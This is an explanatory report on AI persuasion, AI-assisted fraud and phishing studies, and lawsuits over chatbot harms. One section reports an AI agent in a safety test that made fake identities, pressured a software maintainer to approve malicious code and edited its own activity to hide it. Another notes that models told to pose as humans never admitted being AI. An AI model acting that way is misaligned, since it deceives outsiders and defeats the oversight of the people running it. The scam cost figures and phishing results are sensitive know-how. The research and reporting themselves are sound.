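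The instructions that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but they were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies added 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did.

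The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, and conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The evidence for this is limited, because one correlation rests on 15 combinations of model and instructions and the other on eight strategies, so either analysis could miss a moderate relationship. All eight strategies also increased signing by broadly similar amounts, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the result is a reason for caution about explaining every kind of persuasion by the number of facts, since a well-timed prompt may be enough to get a supporter to act even if winning over an opponent takes many facts.

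### Sponsored recommendations

Shops can influence what people buy in the same way, and customers come to a shopping assistant because they want advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored".

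| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same without labels, and told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

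The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so listing these books first had very little effect. Persuasion nearly tripled the sponsored books' share of choices compared with the search page, and all five models had similar effects.

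Labels are the standard protection in advertising, but they did not significantly reduce the effect here. A shopper who sees a label knows that someone has paid for the recommendation, but she still has to work out which of the chatbot's reasons to discount. Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive but also made its persuasion harder to detect, which a shop worried about its reputation might prefer.

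The harm in this experiment was small. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the others on average. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share of the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh. This suggests that some people felt misled even when they had a reasonable book.

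A real shop would probably promote the products with the highest profit margin rather than a random selection, and these may be worse value for the customer. Using the same technique to sell loans or supplements could also do much more damage than selling someone a book they never read. Google DeepMind's experiments with a hidden goal, described earlier, found the largest effects in finance.

### Elections and how long the effects last

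Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in which chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. The chatbots were told to be polite and factual. In all three countries, the ones supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

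A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). This was about four times the average effect of advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, across the experiments, chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases.

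A direct comparison was less favourable to AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people either to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The two were about equally persuasive. Random assignment makes this a fairer test of that chatbot against those videos than using a figure from past elections. However, the experiment covered only three policy issues, and newer models may do better.

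The effects on opinions fade but don't vanish at once. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the tests of what makes models persuasive. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* puts the figure for the US election experiment at about a third. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with experts, a median of 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Among participants who had been asked to donate, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

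A brief effect is enough for a campaign that can choose its timing. If a voter's opinion changes on Monday and changes back by Sunday, the change still counts in an election on Thursday. Similarly, donors and customers have already paid by the time their enthusiasm fades.

### Whether voters would listen

The main reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to real campaigns is that the experiments paid people to take part, whereas a voter can delete a stranger's message without reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet stayed for seven on average. That suggests the conversations held their interest, but they had already agreed to do a study.

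A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. News Central TV reports that about 1 in 25 US participants changed their voting intention. If a campaign persuaded 2% of a million voters to have a similar conversation, and every change went its way, roughly 800 of those 20,000 voters would change their intention, and perhaps 270 of the changes would last a month. That could decide a very close election but few others. Reaching 20% of voters would make the number ten times as large, a bigger increase than any plausible improvement in the chatbot's arguments would produce.

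The objection is much weaker for chatbots that people already use. Shoppers ask them for recommendations, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company that runs a chatbot, or a government that could pressure that company, could try to influence these users without having to find an audience or send unwanted messages, and the users might have no reason to suspect an agenda.

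Covert influence operations, in which a government or group hides its role in a campaign to shape opinion, have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that such operations and some political campaigns now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. The reports include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a document on AI misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. They are evidence that AI is being used this way, but Hackenburg and colleagues do not estimate how many people the conversations persuaded.

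The experiments alone aren't enough to work out that number. They measure the effect of a conversation once it has started, but an operation also needs accounts that platforms don't remove, and strangers who reply and keep talking. It might fail at any of these steps even with an excellent model. On the other hand, some operations may only want to make a view look popular, which the experiments didn't test and which could work even if no single conversation changes anyone's mind.

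### Whether persuasion is a harm

A person who changes her mind because of true and relevant facts has not obviously been harmed. This is rational persuasion under the earlier definitions, and democracies depend on it. Many people would also welcome some of the outcomes in these experiments, such as larger donations to a children's charity. If a chatbot gives a voter 30 accurate facts about a policy she knew little about, she may be better informed than if she had watched an advertisement.

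But the facts may be false, and listeners in the experiments could rarely tell. The facts may also be true but one-sided, like the ten about the diuretic in the earlier example. A chatbot with vast knowledge can find two dozen true points in favour of almost any policy. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A single conversation with an advocate, human or machine, doesn't provide that.

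In a courtroom, one-sided advocacy is acceptable because the other side also has an advocate. If rival campaigns had equally good chatbots and voters listened to both, much of the effect might cancel out, and voters could end up knowing more. The harm would be greater if only one side could afford the best system. Even if campaigns had equal access, the companies that build the models would still hold power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. The results for the small Llama model suggest that persuasive models may not stay expensive for long.

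A chatbot's effect should be compared with that of whatever the conversation replaces. Human canvassers and political advertisers also select their facts and sometimes get them wrong. A chatbot that replaces a misleading leaflet might improve matters even if a fifth of its claims are inaccurate, while one that replaces an hour of reading a good newspaper would probably make them worse. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as an open question, and there are no good figures on what people would otherwise have seen or read.

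For these reasons, a change of opinion is a poor measure of harm. A better one is whether the person ends up believing something false, or makes a choice she would reject if she knew who was behind the advice and what they had left out. By this standard, most donors to Save the Children were probably unharmed, and some of the book buyers were slightly harmed. Voters who changed their minds because of invented statistics were harmed even if they chose the better candidate.

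### Effects of throughput, knowledge and tailoring on expected harm

Throughput most clearly raises N, the number of conversations, because it removes the limit imposed by human labour. If the persuader's case is bad, it also raises q, the chance that a conversation goes wrong, since the unrestricted AI was about 4 points more persuasive than the restricted one. It lowers c, the chance that someone catches the problem in time. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take over an hour, compared with six minutes for a debater's three.

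Better knowledge can raise or lower q. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Better knowledge should therefore mean fewer false beliefs, but also more true facts to use in a one-sided case. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the operator asks for. Asking only for persuasion produces more claims and less accuracy, but an operator who also rewards accuracy might lose little persuasiveness.

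Tailoring has raised the average effect of a conversation only slightly, so it probably has little effect on q for most people, but it could have more effect on c. When a party puts a false claim on a poster, its rivals and journalists can see and answer it, but if a chatbot makes a slightly different false claim to each of 10,000 people in private, nobody else may ever see most of them.

The severity, s, depends mainly on what a person decides and how easily they can reverse it. Most of the change in opinion wears off within a year, which limits the damage from a mistaken view that nobody acts on. But a vote can't be taken back, and savings may be hard to recover. Someone who wants to do harm can therefore get the most from a short-lived effect by asking for the vote or the money before the conversation ends.

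## Fraud, impersonation and deception by people and by AI agents

The work involved in fraud has always limited its scale. A con artist who spends weeks winning one person's trust can't do the same with ten thousand people at once, so he has to choose his victims carefully. Communicative AI reduces the effort needed for much of this work and makes some of it more convincing.

Many frauds rely on social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving up money, information or access. A common form is phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get the recipient of a message to open a link or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person.

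### The stages of a scam

A scammer has to find a target, make contact, build trust and make a request. He also has to keep the victim from checking his story until the money is gone. The process may take a few minutes by email or several months in a romance scam.

AI helps most with the early stages of a fraud. Language models can collect public details about a person, write to her in her own language and keep up a friendly conversation for weeks. They can't stop her from calling her bank or her daughter to check what she has been told, but a cloned voice or an altered video call can make a check appear to succeed.

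*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes how criminals divide the work of romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job.

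In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets, making contact and building trust. Senior specialists then took over to get the money, because a clumsy message at that point could waste weeks of preparation.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. Some compounds were testing whether one worker could use AI to hold several conversations at once. The researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, since forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

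### Tests of AI-written phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had joined a study of targeted marketing. An AI tool researched the participants online and produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. Participants received ordinary spam, an email written by human experts, an email written by the AI alone, or an email written by the AI that a person could correct before it was sent.

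Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training. Small, openly available models wrote tailored emails to 3,310 people who had public information online. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

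In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested 108 older volunteers from two community groups in California. Each received one to three AI-written emails.

| Study | Type of email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam | 12% |
| | Human experts | 54% |
| | AI alone | 54% |
| | AI with human corrections | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
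| | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| | Tailored by a person | 24.2% |
| Heiding and Lermen | AI-written, sent to older adults | 11% |

The rates vary so much between studies partly because the participants had different expectations. The people in the first study had signed up to receive emails, while the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Comparisons within each study are more useful than comparisons between studies.

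In the first study, AI appeared to match human experts who sent everyone a similar, only partly tailored email. The experts' email advertised research projects across many subjects, which suited an audience of students and academics. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, a researcher tailored each email individually and got more than twice as many clicks as the AI. The models in that study were weaker than the best commercial ones, so the gap may have narrowed or closed since.

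Czybik and colleagues also conclude that tailoring by AI almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the benefit, because most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. Among people who did have such information, the click rate for generic emails was 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group and the email. A fair comparison would probably show that tailoring came closer to doubling the click rate.

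More information about the target didn't always make the emails more effective. The click rate was about 12% for people with little or moderate public information and about 6% for those with the most. When the models had more material, they paraphrased it more and departed further from the details that made an email seem personal. People with a large public profile may also be warier of emails from strangers.

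*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 180 US workers who were shown simulated phishing emails written by GPT-4o. The emails had four levels of detail, from the recipient's workplace alone to their job, a colleague's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that participants said they would open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. The survey also suggests why details can backfire, since participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a request would normally arrive by another route. Participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers show what people find plausible but don't predict how many would click at work.

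The lower rate among older adults doesn't mean that they are safer than students. The two groups received different emails, and the older adults were volunteers who knew the study concerned emails, which may have made them more careful. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show how much AI added to the risk. Twelve of the 108 participants clicked, out of 268 emails sent, so the study does show that current safeguards did not prevent models from producing emails that some older people would act on.

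Also, a victim who clicks may still have to enter a password or send money before losing anything, and none of these experiments continued to that stage.

### Building trust over a week

Gressel and colleagues tested AI in the slowest stage of a romance scam. They asked 22 people to text two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but participants thought both were people. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

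Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten) installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner. Several described the AI as an unusually good listener, a quality that also attracts people to companion chatbots. One participant briefly suspected that her partner was an AI because his answers were so caring, but believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

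The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who took part during their normal duties. Workers in scam compounds have far more practice and may face violence if they fail. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may simply have wanted the productivity tool more. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, so the result is evidence that AI can do this work, but the size of its advantage is still unknown.

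Asking a chatbot whether it is human offers little protection. When researchers instructed three leading models to pose as people and then asked them directly, none disclosed that it was an AI in any trial.

Automatic filters did no better. The researchers ran three of them on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money. The filters flagged a few, but always because of an innocent message. A filter that looks for threats or abuse would find neither in a month of kind messages, and a stricter one would also flag conversations between real friends.

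### Whether people can recognise cloned voices

A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice that can speak words she never said. A scammer might use one to pose as a relative in trouble or as a company director who needs an urgent payment.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports an experiment in which participants listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median rate of "same" answers was 100% for two real recordings of one person, 83.3% when one clip was a clone, and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices, though only 26.6% of participants accepted every clone.

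These results may not apply to a call imitating someone the victim knows well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners had never heard the speakers before, whereas people have detailed and reliable memories of the voices of partners and friends. A grandmother might notice something wrong with a clone of her grandson's voice, but an employee who has heard the director speak twice has much less to compare a clone with.

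On the other hand, the listeners in these experiments knew that they had to judge voices, and they were not being frightened. A real scammer can blame a bad line or an injury for sounding strange. He also chooses when to call, and a person who thinks her grandson is in a police cell is unlikely to be listening for flaws in the voice.

### How cheaper approaches create more victims

A scammer breaks even when his success rate equals the cost of each attempt divided by the amount he takes from each victim. If he takes $1,000 from each victim and an attempt costs $5, he needs a success rate of 0.5%, or one victim in 200 attempts. If an attempt costs $0.05, he needs 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

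Suppose a scammer has a list of a million people. About 10,000 are promising targets, each with a 1% chance of falling for the scam, and the other 990,000 each have a 0.02% chance. Contacting a promising target brings in $10 on average, and contacting anyone else brings in 20 cents. If each contact costs $5, the scammer contacts only the promising group and finds 100 victims. If each contact costs five cents, it is profitable to contact everyone, which adds 198 victims, for a total of 298.

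The number of victims has almost tripled, although the message is no more convincing and nobody has become more gullible. The scammer's average success rate has meanwhile fallen from 1% to about 0.03%, so the scam would seem less effective to someone who looked only at that rate.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI-written emails were less than half as effective as a researcher's, but each click cost about a ninth as much. Each AI-written email cost less than $0.03. The researcher took seven minutes per email, which would cost about $0.64 even at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in 2023. Dividing these costs by the click rates gives about $0.30 per click for the AI and $2.64 for the researcher.

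*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of Heiding and colleagues' study, also estimates profits. It assumes that a successful attack yields $136 and, in its middle scenario, that 2.35% of clicks lead to success. A human expert who spends half an hour on each email would then earn about $3.40 an hour, less than the Russian wage. An automated system that needs one minute of attention per email would earn about $100 an hour. Building the system would cost roughly $16,000, so at Russian wages a scammer would need to target about 10,000 people to break even.

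These profits are rough guesses. The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, and the estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Cheaper writing also doesn't lower a scammer's other costs, such as getting accounts that platforms haven't blocked, laundering the money and, in romance scams, using skilled people for the final request. If many scammers flood the same inboxes, people may also become more suspicious, which would reduce every scammer's success rate.

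The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes so much labour. Scammers would have little reason to drop these people if an AI system could keep the conversation going at almost no cost, even when a reply takes a month.

### Recorded losses and what they leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, 22,364 complaints contained references to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the totals for all complaints as 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses. Those with references to AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of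 losses.

The average loss was about $40,000 in the AI-related complaints and $21,000 across all complaints. This doesn't show that AI increases the losses from a scam, because AI may come up more often in complaints about the kinds of fraud that were already the most expensive. Investment scams, in which people often lose large sums, accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

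All of these totals are too low, because many victims never report a fraud. Some are ashamed, and others don't expect to get their money back or still believe that the person they paid was real. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says that the reported losses are probably only a fraction of the true amount. Nobody knows how large that fraction is, or whether victims of AI-assisted scams are more or less likely than other fraud victims to report the crime.

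It is also hard to tell which scams used AI. A victim may recognise a faked video but can't see that her correspondent used a chatbot to translate his messages. If scammers used AI in half of the million cases and one victim in 25 noticed and mentioned it, there would be about 20,000 AI-related complaints. If they used it in only 3% of cases and three quarters of those victims mentioned it, there would be about 22,500. The FBI's figure is compatible with either scenario.

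The count could also include scams carried out without AI, because a complaint about a worthless "AI trading" scheme mentions AI even if a person wrote every message. Even where a scammer did use AI, the victim might have lost the same money without it. Estimating the losses that AI caused would require knowing how many victims the same criminals would have found using their old methods.

The rise in older people's losses is also hard to attribute to AI. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $7.7 billion in 2025, up by more than half from nearly $4.9 billion in 2024, according to figures in HSToday and in Heiding and Lermen. Better AI could have contributed, but so could more reporting, a rise in cryptocurrency fraud or a few very large losses.

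Developers can see some of the ways scammers use their products. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. It's unclear from that count how many people the networks cheated, or whether they soon switched to another model. Developers also can't see what criminals do with models that run on the criminals' own computers, like those in Czybik and colleagues' experiment. Even on a developer's own service, a scammer's request to make a message sound warmer looks the same as one from a shy person writing to someone they like.

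The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can do much of a scammer's work, and the interviews show that some criminals use it daily. Neither the complaints nor the developers' reports can yet show how much more money people have lost because of AI.

### An agent that deceived without instructions

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to trick a software maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

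AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

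AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and not all of them involved deceiving people, so that fraction isn't an estimate of how often the model deceives.

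The test conditions contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm as a result, and it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is under ordinary conditions.

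This case is difficult to place in an ordering by human intent. To the maintainer, it would have looked like deliberate exploitation, with false names and a cover-up. But nobody at AISI wanted to deceive him or stood to gain from it. The closest of the four categories is incentive-driven manipulation, because the agent had a goal and deception was one way to reach it. Even this category is an awkward fit, because the wellness company in the earlier example profited from its customers' distrust, while AISI had set a test that did not require deceiving any outsiders, and the maintainer was not a user of the system.

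If anything here intended to deceive, it was the agent. It planned around the maintainer's likely response, which would count as intent under the weaker accounts described earlier. However, AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. If it took the maintainer for part of a simulation, that would be a dangerous mistake about its situation rather than a willingness to deceive a real person.

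The MIT classification can record a case like this more easily because it can list an AI system as the intentional cause, while an ordering by human intent has no category for a plan that no human made. The problem will grow if companies give agents harder tasks and more freedom to contact people, since an agent could then deceive a stranger while its operator believes it is doing routine work.

### Effects of voice, languages and parallel operation on expected harm

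Running many conversations in parallel mainly raises N, the number of exposures, as it does in political persuasion. As in the example of the million names, this can lower the average q, the chance that an approach succeeds, while increasing the total harm. Its effect on s, the average severity, is less clear. Scammers who pursue poorer targets will take less from each, but losing $500 can do more damage to someone who has only $600 than a larger loss does to someone richer.

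Fluency in many languages also raises N, because it lets scammers work in countries where they couldn't previously hold a conversation. Workers in the compounds already use ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Fluency probably also lowers c, the chance that someone catches the problem in time. People have learned to treat clumsy grammar as a sign of fraud, so a well-written message now gives them false confidence.

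A cloned voice can raise q by making a request more believable. It may affect c more, because many people would check a suspicious message by asking to speak to the sender. If the scammer can answer in the right voice, the check reassures the victim instead of protecting her. Calling the sender back on a number she already has would still work, if she thinks of it.

AI could raise c too. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so it could easily have missed a false alarm rate of 5%, which would be unbearable for someone who receives a hundred emails a day. The German university's commercial filter flagged just 1 of 3,949 phishing emails when the researchers tested it.

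Some checks can stop a scam even when the victim notices nothing odd about the message. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked a link in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

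## How courts, laws and developers' policies treat each kind of harm

The more clearly someone intended a harm, the less damage the law usually requires before holding them responsible. A customer accidentally misinformed by a chatbot has to show that she lost something, but a prosecutor can convict a fraudster even if his lies fooled nobody. The table gives one leading rule for each kind of harm, only as an example, because laws differ between countries.

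| Kind of harm | Rule | Intent required | Damage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental miscommunication | Negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | None; carelessness is enough | A loss |
| Unintended psychological effect | Product liability (California) | None | An injury |
| Incentive-driven manipulation | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | No intent to harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
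| Deliberate exploitation | Fraud by false representation (England and Wales) | Dishonesty, and an aim to gain or to cause loss | None |

### Wrong information from a company's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though a page linked from its reply gave the correct policy. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

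In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Its statement was misleading, as an employee had admitted by email. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement. Finally, this caused a loss, because Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 with the reduction. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

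Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

The finding on reliance matters more for other cases. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, although companies often say that users should check a chatbot's answers. This puts the burden of checking on the company, which can fix an error once for everybody.

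The decision may not apply much beyond that. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and rather superficially analysed, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal never decided whether suitable small print would have protected it. And the chatbot had interpreted the question correctly, so *Moffatt* offers little help with disputes like the earlier "water tablet" example, where the company could argue that the woman's own wording caused the confusion, and she could reply that a careful system would have asked what she meant.

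A more serious claim about medical advice is now before a Californian court. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

### Psychological harm and product liability

Psychological harm seldom comes from a single false statement, so people suing over it mostly argue that the chatbot itself is badly designed. Under product liability law, even a careful maker can be responsible for injuries caused by a defective product.

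California's test for a defective design comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision about an industrial loader. A claimant can succeed by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. She can also succeed by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The factors in that comparison include how likely and how serious the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

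The second route suits sycophancy quite well. A claimant could cite the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as evidence that a less flattering chatbot is possible. OpenAI could answer that it didn't yet know how to build one when she was using GPT-4o.

Causation is harder to prove, since people who are already ill may seek out chatbots. In California, the defendant's conduct normally needs only to have been a substantial factor in the particular person's injury, so worsening an existing illness can count. A court doesn't have to decide whether chatbots cause delusions in general.

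### The suits against Character.AI

The first prominent case never went to trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, whose attachment to one of its characters was described earlier. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to court documents, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before he died.

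In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. A court assumes that the allegations are true at such an early point, so the judge did not rule on what caused the death. The defendants, including Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others.

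The families may have to wait for their money because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes the five settlements as preliminary, and F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that they had not been paid. Forty state attorneys general are negotiating a separate settlement over allegations that chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and exposed children to sexualised and abusive conversations.

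The states also worry about who will get the children's chat histories. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology, but the company's lawyer told the court that Disney is not interested in that data. Archer (2026) reports in *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* that in November a coalition of attorneys general asked the judge to halt the sale, saying Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began.

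### The suits against OpenAI

A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Five of the eight cases discussed in the request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

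By December there were 33 cases. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families cannot rely on strict product liability and have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The families say that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a defect.

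OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. In product liability, misuse is a much stronger defence if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI will find that difficult to argue about distressed users, since it publishes estimates of how many people show signs of suicidal intent in a week.

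Courts have so far mostly decided where and how the families may sue. For example, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate and his mother's sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that both suits could continue. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide.

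Other suits concern whether a developer has any duty to people who have never used its chatbot. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed an account belonging to Van Rootselaar in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. The claimants say two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for doing so.

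In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits over the shooting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argued that chatbot conversations are protected speech, that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, and that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The last point matters because therapists are expected to act under Californian law when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

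Under a broad duty to warn, a safety system that flagged 1 in 100,000 of 800 million weekly users for violent talk would produce 8,000 reports a week, nearly all about people who would never hurt anyone. A duty limited to cases in which trained reviewers find a credible threat would produce far fewer reports, and it would still cover the Tumbler Ridge case if the claimants' account is right.

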